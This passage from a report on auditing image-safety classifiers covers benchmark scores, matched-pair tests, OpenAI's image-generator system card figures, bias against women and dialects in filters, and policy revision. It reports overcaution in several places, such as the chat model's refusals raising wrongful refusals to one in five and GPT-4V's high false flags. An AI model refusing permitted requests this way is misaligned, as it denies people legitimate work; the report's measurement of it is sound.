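| Self-harm | 0.590 (GPT-4V and LLaVA) | 0.552 |
| Health | 0.575 (LLaVA) | Not tested |
| Spam | 0.537 (GPT-4V) | 0.633 |
| Hate | 0.533 (Q16) | 0.506 |

The classifiers detected sexual and shocking images best, with average F1 scores close to 0.8. They did worst on hate, where the highest score was 0.533. Researchers often combine Q16 with NudeNet and treat an image as unsafe if either flags it. That combination reached an F1 of 0.665 across the categories the two covered. GPT-4V reached 0.709 overall, but classifying 1,000 images took about 50 minutes and cost about $20.

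The F1 scores for hate do not show how differently Q16 and GPT-4V err. Q16 missed 30.6% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged 16.6% of the acceptable ones. GPT-4V missed only 14.4% but wrongly flagged 42.5%, though some of those flags may have been refusals to answer rather than judgments of hate. Qu and colleagues suggest that missed hate may matter more to services and platforms, which would favour GPT-4V. But a live service could hardly use a filter that blocked two in five acceptable pictures of this kind. Both classifiers also missed the same 58 hateful images, including a tattooed swastika and an antisemitic caricature known as the Happy Merchant.

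The F1 scores for hate are also low partly because few of the test images were hateful. The error rates and F1 scores imply that hateful images made up only about 15% or 16% of the hate portion. If the share had been 40%, as in the benchmark as a whole, the same error rates would have produced an F1 of 0.71 for Q16 and 0.69 for GPT-4V. A ranking of categories by F1 therefore partly reflects how many violations the researchers collected for each. If only 0.5% of images were hateful, the same error rates would mean that only about 2% of Q16's flags and 1% of GPT-4V's were correct.

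### Photographs and generated images

Qu and colleagues also compared the classifiers' F1 scores on images from the web with their scores on generated ones.

| Classifier and category | Web images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's filter, sexual | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NSFW Detector, sexual | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet, sexual | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| Q16, violence | 0.693 | 0.612 |
| GPT-4V, violence | 0.774 | 0.712 |
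| GPT-4V, hate | 0.556 | 0.254 |
| Multi-headed classifier, sexual | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| LLaVA, all categories | 0.426 | 0.634 |

The multi-headed classifier was trained on generated images and did better on them than on real-world images. NSFW Detector, NudeNet and Q16 were trained on real-world images and did worse on generated ones in the comparisons shown. This fits the explanation that classifiers struggle with kinds of image missing from their training data, though LLaVA and InstructBLIP also did better on generated images. Differences in prevalence could account for some of the gaps, especially GPT-4V's large gap on hate. Across all categories, GPT-4V's scores on the two sources were almost the same (0.712 and 0.707).

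To understand the errors, the researchers grouped the misclassified images by similarity and looked at the image closest to the centre of each group. Two features stood out among the generated images. Some showed nudity or fighting in an artistic style, and others were grids of four or nine smaller images.

They then tested both features directly. They chose 40 realistic sexual or violent images that NSFW Detector, NudeNet or Q16 had classified correctly. They used Stable Diffusion to turn each image into an oil painting at six strengths, and arranged copies of it in grids of four, nine and sixteen. Removing sets in which the content had changed left 17 originals and 153 variations. The classifiers generally recognised fewer of the images as the style became stronger or the grid larger.

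This is better evidence than the comparison of web and generated images, because each variation keeps roughly the same content as its original. The effect may still be somewhat exaggerated, because the classifiers had got all the originals right and any change could only make the results worse. The sample of 17 is also small. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about whether unsafe content remains unsafe when it appears as art. They judged the content regardless of style, so a classifier that had learned an exception for paintings would score lower on this test even if a service wanted that exception.

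### Newer scores on the same benchmark

SafeGuard-VL's overall F1 of 0.722 is slightly higher than GPT-4V's, although Piao and colleagues left out two of the 11 categories. It beat the best earlier classifier only on sexual images and spam. On hate, it scored higher than GPT-4V but lower than Q16. The other specialised models in that study scored far lower overall, with 0.473 for ShieldGemma 2 and 0.436 for QwenGuard.

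A classifier can score much higher on a benchmark if it was trained on images from that benchmark. Qu and colleagues trained a simple CLIP-based classifier on 80% of UnsafeBench, and it reached an F1 of 0.859 on the rest but averaged only 0.752 on five other datasets. GPT-4V, without that training, averaged 0.830 on those five. Their best model overall, a version of LLaVA also trained on UnsafeBench, scored 0.844 on the benchmark and 0.836 on the other datasets. A high score on UnsafeBench is therefore more convincing if the model was not trained on the benchmark's other images and also does well on other datasets.

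Many classifiers score much lower on some test sets than on others. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on several test sets in *SafeAtlas-VL*. LLaVAShield's F1 was 98.9% on a set that pairs images with user requests but 45.2% on a set of harmful and harmless images. LlavaGuard scored 75.6% on its own developers' test set and 36.7% on a different one. The sets differ in how they define unsafe content and how much of it they contain, so the gaps are not purely differences in skill.

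The researchers' choices may also have helped their own model, SafeAtlas Guard. They set its threshold separately for each benchmark, using that benchmark's validation data where available, whereas the operator of a live service has to choose a threshold before knowing what images will arrive. For their own image set, they kept only pictures on which two OpenAI models agreed, which probably removed many of the boundary cases an auditor most needs to see.

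### Tests built from targeted cases

A random sample may contain no history poster with a swastika, in which case it cannot show whether a classifier handles one correctly. An auditor can instead list the distinctions in the policy and build test cases for each.

HateCheck, which Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues published in 2021, measures errors against stated categories for classifiers that detect hate speech in text. It has 3,728 short test cases for 29 functions, such as recognising a threat, a slur or hate expressed through a question. For eleven of the functions, the test cases are acceptable sentences that resemble hate, including reclaimed slurs and posts that quote hateful words to condemn them. The researchers created many of the cases by filling templates with the names of seven groups.

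HateCheck tested two commercial tools and models trained on common datasets. The models were too sensitive to particular words and often flagged statements that condemned hate. An overall score would not have shown why the models made these errors. The paper also warns that its tests are better at finding weaknesses than at proving a classifier works well, because a classifier that handles simple test sentences may still fail on real posts.

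For images, the equivalent is a matched pair of pictures that differ, as far as possible, only in the detail that is decisive under the policy. The pairs below assume a policy that prohibits sexualised nudity, the celebration of Nazism and graphic violence.

| What the pair tests | Image to block | Image to allow |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of nudity | A nude figure in a sexual pose | The same figure in a neutral pose, with anatomical labels |
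| Attitude to a symbol | A cheering crowd under a swastika banner | The same crowd under a banner with the swastika crossed out |
| Meaning of a symbol | A Nazi armband | A swastika on a Hindu temple |
| Cause of an injury | An open wound during a knife fight | A similar wound during surgery |
| Blood or paint | A man lying in blood | The same man lying in paint beside an open tin |

The auditor should give credit only when the classifier judges both images in a pair correctly, as the Policy Shift Score does. A classifier that flags 90% of the images it should block and 90% of the images it should allow has a recall of 90%, but it can get at most 10% of the pairs right. SafeEditBench has such matched pairs, made with an image editor, but Piao and colleagues scored each image separately, so their F1 scores do not show how often a model classified both images in a pair correctly.

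*EviSafe* (Li and Liu, 2026) applies a similar idea to chat models that accept images. It uses 1,181 scenarios, each combining an image with text, and 2,452 variants that change the evidence relevant to safety. Li and Liu argue that counting refusals cannot show whether a model refused for the right reason. Counting blocked images has the same limitation, since a filter may block a picture of a Nazi rally because it shows a crowd. If the filter still blocks the picture after the auditor removes every Nazi symbol, it was probably not applying the rule on hate.

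Building exact pairs takes work, and an edit can accidentally change more than the intended detail. *FVH-Bench* uses a looser method for its detector test, combining 500 generated images that people confirmed as harmful with 200 harmless ones in the same visual formats. A detector that flags images based on format alone would therefore have a high false positive rate.

Two hundred acceptable images can expose that kind of failure, but they are too few to predict how a filter would behave in a live service. If a classifier wrongly flagged four of them, its false positive rate would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 5%. Among 995,000 acceptable images, that range would mean about 5,000 to 50,000 wrongful blocks. The auditor also chose the targeted cases for their difficulty, so they do not represent ordinary use. They help a service find out which distinctions its classifier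 fails to make, but it also needs a random sample to estimate how often those failures affect users.

### What OpenAI published in 2025

OpenAI published missed violations and wrongful refusals for GPT-4o's image generator. An automated grader judged each result against the company's own policies. The table combines results for conversations written by outside testers, conversations generated by an AI system, and prompts meant to resemble real use. The first figure in each cell is for prompt and output blocking alone, and the second adds refusals by the chat model.

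| Test | Examples | Violating outputs | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erotic content, outside testers | 364 | 2.9% → 2.1% | 8.8% → 11.6% |
| Erotic content, AI-generated | 927 | 1.0% → 0.8% | 12.5% → 14.1% |
| Violent, abusive or hateful, outside testers | 1,266 | 8.6% → 4.8% | 8.3% → 20.5% |
| Violent, abusive or hateful, AI-generated | 1,627 | 4.1% → 3.2% | 11.1% → 17.9% |
| Illicit activities, outside testers | 25 | 0.1% → 0.1% | 4.1% → 4.1% |
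| Illicit activities, AI-generated | 309 | 2.8% → 2.3% | 2.6% → 5.2% |
| Prompts resembling real use, all areas | Not given | 7.1% → 6.8% | 0.4% → 0.7% |

The chat model's refusals caused the largest increase in wrongful refusals for violent, abusive or hateful material. In the outside testers' conversations, they prevented some violations but raised the rate of wrongful refusals from about one in twelve to one in five. OpenAI's policy allowed hateful symbols in educational contexts, so blocking the teacher's swastika poster would count as a wrongful refusal. The card does not separate hate from violence, so readers can't tell how often the system made that mistake.

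Wrongful refusals almost disappeared on prompts resembling real use, as one would expect if most users ask for images far from the boundary. The higher rate of violating outputs is harder to interpret because OpenAI does not give the number of prompts or the share that sought prohibited images. The 7% figure therefore does not show that 7% of the pictures people made with the service broke its rules.

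The illicit activities test has only 25 examples, so one violating output would be 4%, and a rate of 0.1% cannot be a simple share of the results. OpenAI may have averaged repeated runs or graded scores, but the card does not explain the calculation.

OpenAI also tested a classifier designed to detect photorealistic children in uploaded pictures, using close to 4,000 images. It identified 97% of the children, but 20% of the images it labelled as showing a child did not show one. The company had tuned it to label uncertain cases as children because the service did not let users edit photographs of children at launch. The test set contained more children than adults, so a larger share of the "child" labels would probably be wrong in a service where most uploaded photographs show adults.

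### What OpenAI published in 2026

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) separates the image check from the prompt check. OpenAI let the model generate pictures from prompts designed to provoke violations. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI counted the picture as violating if the consensus was that it broke the policy. OpenAI then looked at which of these pictures each check would have stopped.

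| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images graded as violating | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violating images missed by the image check alone | 87 (12.7%) | 107 (23.1%) |
| Violating images missed by both checks | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Images that were acceptable or stopped | 99.1% | 99.2% |

The checks performed quite differently in the two modes, although the final results in the last row are similar. In thinking mode, in which the model reasons before it draws, the two checks together missed 12.5% of violating images, more than three times the share in standard mode. The final results were similar because the thinking model made far fewer violating images. OpenAI had trained it to turn harmful requests into acceptable pictures. The violations that remained may have been subtler and harder to detect.

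These rates depend on the automated grader. Asking it ten times reduces random mistakes but not consistent ones. If the grader and the image check apply the policy wrongly in the same way, they can both accept a violating picture. That picture is then never counted as a violation, so the measured recall is too high. Having people label a random sample of the pictures the grader accepted would show how often this happens.

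The September card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 instead counts prompts by outcome. OpenAI reports that the two new models showed a violating image for 1.09% and 1.41% of the prompts, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. The differences in these rates were not statistically significant, either overall or in any category. Rates were highest for violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, at 2.86% and 3.27% for the two new models.

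Some of the category figures are based on very few images. The card does not give the number of prompts per category, but the percentages for sexual content are consistent with a set of 193 prompts. The reported 0.52% would then represent one image, with a 95% confidence interval from nearly zero to almost 3%. The figures for extremism are consistent with a set of 39 prompts. Both new models have a rate of 0.00% in that category, but with so few prompts the true rate could be as high as 9%.

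Neither 2026 card reports wrongful refusals. The September card lists a higher share of blocked prompts as better because OpenAI wrote the prompts to produce violations. A system that blocked every prompt would show no violating images and get a perfect score for blocking. To measure how often the system wrongly refuses requests like those of the teacher and the nursing student, OpenAI would have to add acceptable requests that resemble prohibited ones, as it did in 2025.

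### What buyers of classifiers can find out

Developers who use someone else's classifier often know less about its errors. OpenAI's moderation model checks images for sexual content, violence and self-harm, but the published accuracy figures cover only text and date from the model's release in September 2024. For sexual text, it scored 0.950 on a measure that combines precision and recall over all thresholds, where 1 is perfect. Developers cannot infer from this score how often the model would mistake an anatomical drawing for pornography.

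For most categories, a service can audit a classifier itself before adopting it. It generally cannot do so for child sexual abuse material, because it may not lawfully collect the test images. Tech Policy Press notes that trust and safety engineers typically cannot find out key performance measures for a vendor's model, such as its false negative rate on AI-generated abuse images. They often cannot learn whether the vendor trained the model on real abuse images or combined separate detectors for signs such as nudity and apparent age. The combined approach can miss abuse in which the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not explicit.

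## Checking whether errors fall unevenly on people and art

A classifier can have a low false positive rate overall and still block acceptable pictures of one group far more often than those of another. To check for this, an auditor collects images that people agree are acceptable, sorts them by who or what they show, and compares the groups' false positive rates.

Since every image is acceptable, every flag is an error, and the auditor needs no explicit or violent pictures. This works only if the policy allows every image in the sample. If the policy bans swimwear, and the women in the sample wear swimwear while the men wear suits, a filter that enforces the ban will correctly flag more women.

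### Everyday photographs of women and men

Leu and colleagues applied this method to NSFW-CNN, LAION's NSFW Detector and Stable Diffusion's filter. They used photographs from Google Conceptual Captions (GCC) and MSCOCO for which annotators had recorded the perceived gender and skin tone of the people shown. GCC consists of pictures gathered automatically from the web, while MSCOCO contains photographs of common objects in everyday scenes. The researchers kept photographs in which everyone appeared to have the same gender, 11,106 from GCC and 11,628 from MSCOCO, and added a control set of 11,685 photographs without people. The table shows the false positive rates.

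| Classifier | GCC, women | GCC, men | MSCOCO, women | MSCOCO, men | No people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.25% | 0.21% | 0.83% | 0.24% | 0.09% |
| NSFW Detector | 18.53% | 0.66% | 5.12% | 0.80% | 0.01% |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 5.55% | 4.11% | 1.25% | 1.24% | 1.12% |

(The paper prints 0.397% for NSFW-CNN on the control set, but the classifier flagged only 10 of the 11,685 photographs.)

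NSFW Detector was 28 times as likely to flag a GCC photograph of women as one of men. Using it to clean these photographs would raise the ratio of pictures of men to pictures of women from 1.75 to about 2.1. Stable Diffusion's filter had a much smaller gap on GCC and almost none on MSCOCO.

Leu and colleagues treated all the photographs as acceptable, without having raters check each one against a written policy. They acknowledge that GCC's looser collection method may have let in more pictures that resemble NSFW material. This could explain part of the gap, since NSFW Detector flagged far fewer women in MSCOCO than in GCC. But the researchers found that most of the women in the flagged photographs were doing ordinary things such as eating, playing sports or posing for a camera. Few men were flagged, and many of them had features that people associate with femininity.

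All three classifiers flagged lighter-skinned people more often. On GCC, NSFW Detector flagged 8.4% of photographs of lighter-skinned people and 1.9% of photographs of darker-skinned people. For Stable Diffusion's filter, the rates were 5.2% and 1.6%. The lighter-skinned group was about eight times as large, and NSFW-CNN's rate for darker-skinned people is based on one flagged photograph. The paper does not break down skin tone by gender, so a different mix of women and men could explain some of the difference. That mix could explain NSFW Detector's entire difference only if women made up about 43% of the lighter-skinned group and 7% of the darker-skinned group, which seems unlikely.

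Only GCC had age labels. In photographs of people aged about 15 to 29, NSFW Detector flagged 12.3%, compared with 3.5% for older adults under 65 and 1.2% for children. Stable Diffusion's filter flagged photographs of children most often, at 9.1%. The paper's text and table disagree about which classifier showed which pattern. Many of the flagged children were babies in nappies or without clothes. A family album should presumably allow such pictures, but a cautious image service might block them on purpose, in which case the flags would not be errors.

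Leu and colleagues used heat maps to find which parts of a picture led to a flag. For NSFW-CNN, they used Grad-CAM, a method that traces a decision back through the network to the regions that contributed most. For NSFW Detector and Stable Diffusion's filter, they hid random parts of the picture and recorded how the result changed. NSFW Detector's maps centred on faces in almost every picture. In one, the map highlighted a woman's face although a man beside her showed much more skin. NSFW-CNN also reacted to hands and to people eating. Stable Diffusion's filter reacted to the food itself, including sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts, perhaps because their shapes resemble some of its undisclosed concepts.

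A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a classifier's output, but not why. In a close-up of a woman eating, for example, the face, the open mouth or the amount of skin could affect the result. An auditor could test whether the face matters by covering or replacing it and classifying the picture again.

The researchers didn't measure false negative rates because they lacked well-labelled explicit images and had ethical concerns about collecting them. The audit therefore can't show whether NSFW Detector catches a larger share of explicit pictures of women in return for its extra false positives, or misses a larger share of explicit pictures of men. The groups were also unequal in size. Annotators labelled gender as they perceived it, using two classes, so the audit doesn't measure errors for people who fit neither.

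Stable Diffusion's filter looked worse in a comparison of flag counts. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) found that women accounted for 35.04% of the original images but 51.61% of the unsafe labels, so women were about twice as likely to be flagged as everyone else. Some of those flags may have been correct, so the figure is not directly comparable with a gap in false positive rates.

### Nudes in art

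Art is a harder test, because people disagree about whether a nude painting is acceptable in the first place. Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, counted all artistic nudity as safe. They tested NudeNet, Yahoo's OpenNSFW2 and Private Detector, which the dating app Bumble developed, on three collections:

- 143 contemporary works that social media companies had removed or restricted, supplied by the campaign group Don't Delete Art
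- 3,173 nudes from WikiArt, an online art collection
- 3,043 pornographic images from Reddit

The last row of the table shows a method that the researchers built themselves.

| Classifier | Censored art flagged | WikiArt nudes flagged | WikiArt, women | WikiArt, men | Pornography flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 8.3% | 5.5% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9% | 35.8% | 35.0% | 35.7% | 94.7% |
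| Private Detector | 21.5% | 7.4% | 7.7% | 4.5% | 72.2% |
| CLIP with text descriptions | 15.3% | 2.1% | – | – | 82.8% |

The first column overstates how often these classifiers would flag contemporary art in general, because the sample contains only works that a platform had already censored. Private Detector flagged the least art of the three existing classifiers, but it also missed more than a quarter of the pornography, so it may simply be less likely to flag nudity of any kind.

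NudeNet and Private Detector flagged nude women more often than nude men, while OpenNSFW2 did not. These gaps are far smaller than NSFW Detector's gap on clothed people. The classifiers generally flagged pictures from before 1900 at the highest rates. Style also seemed to matter. All three classifiers flagged 81 of the WikiArt nudes. Of those, 11 were by Zinaida Serebriakova, who had only 53 works in the collection, and three were by Amedeo Modigliani, who had 54. Serebriakova's realistic figures probably look more like photographs than Modigliani's elongated ones, but the study did not test this explanation.

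More training on art did not solve the problem. After Riccio and colleagues retrained the three classifiers on WikiArt nudes and pornography, all of them correctly classified more than 95% of new images from those two sources, but they still flagged around 40% of the censored works. Private Detector's rate on those works rose from 21.5% to about 42%. The classifiers had apparently learned what older paintings look like, which helped little with contemporary photographs.

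Adding text helped more. The researchers used CLIP to compare each picture with five descriptions of artistic nudity, such as "Fine Art Nudity", and five of pornography, such as "Obscene Nudity". These described the two classes and included nothing about the particular work, its title or its maker. Flags on the censored works fell to 15.3%, but the method missed 17.2% of the pornography, about four times as much as NudeNet. The missed images mostly showed women in refined poses and lighting, so pornography that imitates a studio portrait might get past this method. A caption or an artist's statement would be a different kind of evidence because it is about the particular work.

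### Newer classifiers and image generators

Newer classifiers can be much more accurate overall. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, OpenAI's moderation model agreed with human labels on 89.2% of 400 generated images, compared with 59.0% for Stable Diffusion's filter. That comparison does not separate errors by group, so a service can't assume that the gaps between groups shrank along with the total number of errors.

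In *Architecture Matters*, Zawadzka and Głomb (2026) used the GCC photographs again to compare older NSFW classifiers with vision-language models that give a decision and a written reason. Two models were stricter with pictures of men, and two removed more pictures of women. Reasoning before deciding did not consistently reduce the gap. Newer designs therefore still treat men and women unevenly, but a service can no longer assume that the bias is against women, so it has to test the model it uses.

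With generated images, auditors also have to separate the generator's behaviour from the classifier's. *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (2023) proposed comparing how often a filter labels outputs "sexual" by gender. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) made a similar comparison for two versions of Stable Diffusion, using a 2018 NSFW detector to measure how often the generator sexualised women. If the detector flags more women than men, the generator may have drawn women with less clothing, or the detector may be stricter with them. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) partly solves this by measuring the proportion of visible skin directly. An auditor could then compare only women and men who show similar amounts of skin.

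Refusals by image services are uneven too. *CuRe* (2025) reports that DALL·E 3 produced 33.5% of the images requested of people, 78.5% for art and at least 94% for four other subjects, such as food and architecture. Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced 98.8% of the images of people. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026), DALL·E 3 refused 72% of political prompts in Simplified Chinese about China, 50% of those in Russian about Russia and under 17% of those for English-speaking countries, while Google's Imagen 3 refused none.

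Neither study shows whether a written rule or a faulty filter caused the refusals. In the political test, language, country and subject matter changed together. An auditor could separate language from the other two by asking for the same politician in several languages. Both companies have since replaced these generators, and OpenAI's 2026 system cards don't report wrongful refusals, so outsiders can't tell from them whether the newer services refuse some groups more often.

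### Dialects and identity terms

Researchers studying hate speech in text found uneven errors years earlier. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews this work. A 2018 study showed that classifiers can treat a group's name as a sign of abuse if it appears too often in abusive training examples. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. That year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber also found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

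Part of the problem was in the labels. When Sap and colleagues told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably written in, the annotators became less likely to call it offensive. A later study found that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

Researchers responded by changing annotators' instructions, using more balanced training data and writing test sentences that vary only the group's name, but commercial products still have the problem. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate. They flagged too many reclaimed slurs and replies to hate speech, but missed coded attacks, especially on LGBTQIA+ people.

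The same weakness affects image services that check prompts. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, had GPT-5.4 rewrite 2,216 harmful and 2,400 acceptable prompts (4,616 in total) in five dialects of English. The table compares three prompt filters on the standard version and two of the dialects.

| Filter and prompts | Standard | African American English | Chicano English |
|---|---|---|---|
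| NSFW-T, acceptable prompts flagged | 15.6% | 32.4% | 43.8% |
| NSFW-T, harmful prompts flagged | 71.6% | 88.1% | 76.1% |
| LatentGuard, acceptable prompts flagged | 3.8% | 8.1% | 2.8% |
| LatentGuard, harmful prompts flagged | 37.3% | 52.4% | 45.2% |
| OpenAI's moderation model, acceptable prompts flagged | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI's moderation model, harmful prompts flagged | 30.0% | 26.9% | 28.2% |

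NSFW-T's false positive rate nearly tripled on Chicano English, hardly changed on Indian English, and fell on Jamaican English. OpenAI's model missed slightly more harmful prompts when they were in dialect. LatentGuard flagged harmful prompts at a higher rate in dialect, which Kim and colleagues describe as a form of over-flagging, although catching more harmful prompts is normally an improvement.

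The researchers then tested whether the filters were just reacting to unfamiliar text. They added random typos to the standard prompts until the text embeddings had moved as far as they did in the dialect versions. The typos barely changed NSFW-T's false positive rate, so features of the dialects must have triggered most of the extra flags. The images Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced had almost the same safety scores for dialect and standard prompts. A service with this problem would therefore have to fix its prompt filter rather than its image classifier.

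In their experiment, a filter trained only on standard English had false positive rates that differed by 11.5 percentage points on average between standard English and the dialects. Retraining with equal amounts of all six varieties eliminated the difference, and even 1% of dialect prompts brought it below 0.2 points. But the same AI translation process produced the training and test prompts, and no native speakers wrote or checked them. Real users' prompts vary more, so a small sample of dialect might not be enough.

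### Finding the source of a gap

A gap can come from the written rule, the labels, the training data or the threshold, and each needs a different repair. It can also come from the auditor's own pictures. The tests in the table change one of these factors at a time.

| Possible source | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor's pictures | The women in the sample wear less than the men | Compare pictures matched for clothing, pose and visible skin |
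| The written rule | The policy bans female nipples but not male ones | Have trained raters apply the policy with and without that clause |
| The labels | Annotators called ordinary dialect offensive | Relabel a random sample of training items from each group under detailed guidelines |
| The training data | The training set has few acceptable pictures of women | Retrain with more of them, keeping the labelling rule and threshold the same |
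| The threshold | One cut-off turns a small difference in scores into many extra flags | Calculate both error rates for each group at several thresholds |

Edited pairs are the most direct way to rule out differences between the pictures. *Gender Slopes* (2020) gives the condition that a classifier has to meet, here written for a flag:

P(flag | picture x showing a woman) = P(flag | the same picture edited to show a man)

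An auditor could make two versions of the nursing student's anatomical drawing, one of a woman and one of a man, with the same pose, labels and background. If the classifier blocks only the drawing of the woman, those shared features can't explain the difference. But if the policy bans female nipples and has no medical exception, the correct decision may also differ between the two drawings. The auditor should therefore start with clothed figures, or with drawings that the policy allows for both sexes.

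The edit must also change nothing else. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) describes how annotators checked that edited faces changed sex correctly and kept their other features. Ordinary photo sets lack this control, and Hirota (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, warns that unrelated features can distort the gaps measured on them. A classifier can pass every paired test and still flag more women in live use, because the pictures of women and men on a service differ in more than sex.

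These tests suggest that the gaps found so far have different causes. No sensible rule prohibits a woman's face or a doughnut, so NSFW Detector's gap on everyday photographs probably comes from its training images or their labels. The best check would be to retrain it on a documented set. For Stable Diffusion's filter, an auditor could record which of the 17 concepts exceeds its threshold for each image of a woman that was wrongly flagged, then adjust only that concept.

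For nudity, the rule accounts for much more of the difference. Studies that count nude pictures with NudeNet apply different rules. *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning* (2025) counts female breasts but not male ones. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) counts both, along with bare feet, armpits and bellies. A picture of a shirtless man therefore counts as nude only under the second rule, even if the detector performs identically.

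The same is true of art. In an example from *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026), an AI judge described a "nude female statue" and then reported a violation because its breasts and buttocks were visible. The judge had recognised the statue, so training it on more statues probably wouldn't help, but an exception for sculpture might. The museum policy that Song and colleagues wrote blocks exposed female nipples except in classical art, including paintings and sculpture. Majumdar and colleagues used guidelines that count even a drawing of a hanging as graphic imagery, so a classifier that flags one is correct under them.

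A threshold rarely creates a gap on its own, but it determines how many people the gap affects. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that a widely used text model scored African American English as 1.8 times more toxic on average than standard American English, and argues that a seemingly neutral threshold turns such scores into discrimination. Setting a separate threshold for each group could narrow the gap, but the service would have to guess the gender or race of each person pictured, and two equally revealing pictures could get different decisions.

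### What equal error rates can and cannot fix

If false positive rates are equal, an acceptable picture of a woman is as likely to be blocked as an acceptable picture of a man. That is a reasonable minimum for a service meant to allow both. Publishing the rates can also put pressure on companies. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) recounts how face-analysis companies substantially reduced their error gaps after the 2018 *Gender Shades* audit exposed high error rates for darker-skinned women.

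But a service could also close NSFW Detector's gap by wrongly blocking 18.5% of men's pictures, so an auditor should report each group's rates, not only the difference between them. False negative rates matter too, because a filter may wrongly block acceptable pictures of each group equally often and still miss more sexualised or abusive pictures of one group. *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (2025) tests for this in image generators by changing only the race in prompts that a service ought to refuse.

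Even if a classifier has the same error rates for two groups, its flags can be less reliable for one of them. Suppose a service generates 10,000 pictures of women and 10,000 of men, and 2% of the pictures of women violate its policy, compared with 0.2% of the pictures of men. The classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% for both groups.

| | Violations flagged | Acceptable pictures flagged | Precision |
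|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 180 | 98 | 65% |
| Men | 18 | 100 | 15% |

About the same number of acceptable pictures are lost in each group, but a flag on a picture of a man is much more likely to be wrong. When prevalence differs between groups, a classifier that makes any false positives can't equalise precision and both error rates, so the service has to choose which to equalise for its purpose. The false positive rate is the better choice for wrongful blocking, because precision also depends on how many violating pictures other people request.

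Equalizing error rates also doesn't fix a bad rule, such as one that treats women's and men's chests differently or makes no exception for art. If a classifier blocks a nude painting, Riccio and colleagues would call that an error, while a service that bans all nudity would call it correct. In the 2025 thesis *Human aesthetics under the representational power of Artificial Intelligence*, Riccio therefore asks for more openness and accountability in how platforms govern nudity, as well as better classifiers.

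A rule can also leave out harm to a group. *What counts as harm?* tested commercial image-recognition tools on 100 thumbnails from pornographic videos. The tools missed acts such as strangulation but flagged guns as violence. If a service's definition of violence covers weapons but not strangulation, its audit will count those misses as correct decisions.

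## How categories are revised

When a category's definition has a gap, someone has to rewrite the definition, because a more accurate classifier cannot fill the gap. The service then has to find out which images get a different label under the new definition.

### The revision cycle

A careful revision has seven steps:

1. Something prompts it. Users may keep winning the same kind of appeal, an audit may reveal that annotators disagree about one clause, an incident may expose a gap, or a law may change, as when the EU banned tools for making non-consensual intimate images.
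2. Policy staff collect boundary cases, images so close to the edge of a category that a small change in the rule changes their label.
3. They redraft the rule and the enforcement guideline.
4. Reviewers try the draft on the reference set, a collection of images with carefully agreed labels.
5. Annotators relabel the training and test images that the new rule could affect.
6. Engineers update the classifier and choose a new threshold.
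7. The service records the date, the old and new wording, the reasons and the test results.

The reference set should include ordinary pictures as well as boundary cases so that reviewers can catch unintended effects, such as a new clause about swastikas changing the label of a tiled floor. At least two reviewers should label each image independently. If they disagree, the team can reword the draft before annotators spend weeks applying it.

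Retraining can shift all of a classifier's scores, so the old threshold may no longer suit it. A threshold of 0.70 that used to block 2% of acceptable images might now block 5%. Engineers use the new labels to compare the share of acceptable images blocked and the share of unsafe images missed at several thresholds. A classifier that reads the policy and returns only a decision has no threshold to reset, but the team still has to measure its errors again.

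Meta lists at least 25 dates on which it revised its former hate speech rule between May 2018 and February 2024, eight of them in 2020. A researcher can use such a list to work out which version applied when annotators labelled a dataset. Dates and wording alone do not show how many posts changed label with each revision, so a service should record that too.

### Ten pictures under a revised rule

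Suppose an image service blocks every picture that shows a swastika, and teachers keep appealing. The policy staff write a draft, try it on ten boundary cases and then correct it:

- **Old rule:** Block any picture that shows a swastika.
- **First draft:** Block any picture that shows a swastika, unless it includes educational text, opposes Nazism or shows a religious use.
- **Final rule:** Keep the first draft, but also block any picture that presents Nazism as admirable, whatever text or symbols it includes.

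| | Picture | Old rule | First draft | Final rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | History poster with a swastika, dates and an explanation | Block | Allow | Allow |
| 2 | Swastika on a white background | Block | Block | Block |
| 3 | Realistic 1930s rally with swastika banners, no text | Block | Block | Block |
| 4 | The same rally on a textbook page, with a caption | Block | Allow | Allow |
| 5 | Protest placard with a crossed-out swastika | Block | Allow | Allow |
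| 6 | Swastika carved on a Hindu temple | Block | Allow | Allow |
| 7 | Heroic portrait of a man in a swastika armband, headed "History lesson" | Block | Allow | Block |
| 8 | Model aeroplane with a small swastika on its tail | Block | Block | Block |
| 9 | Cartoon mocking Hitler, who wears a swastika | Block | Allow | Allow |
| 10 | Heroic poster of Hitler without any swastika | Allow | Allow | Block |

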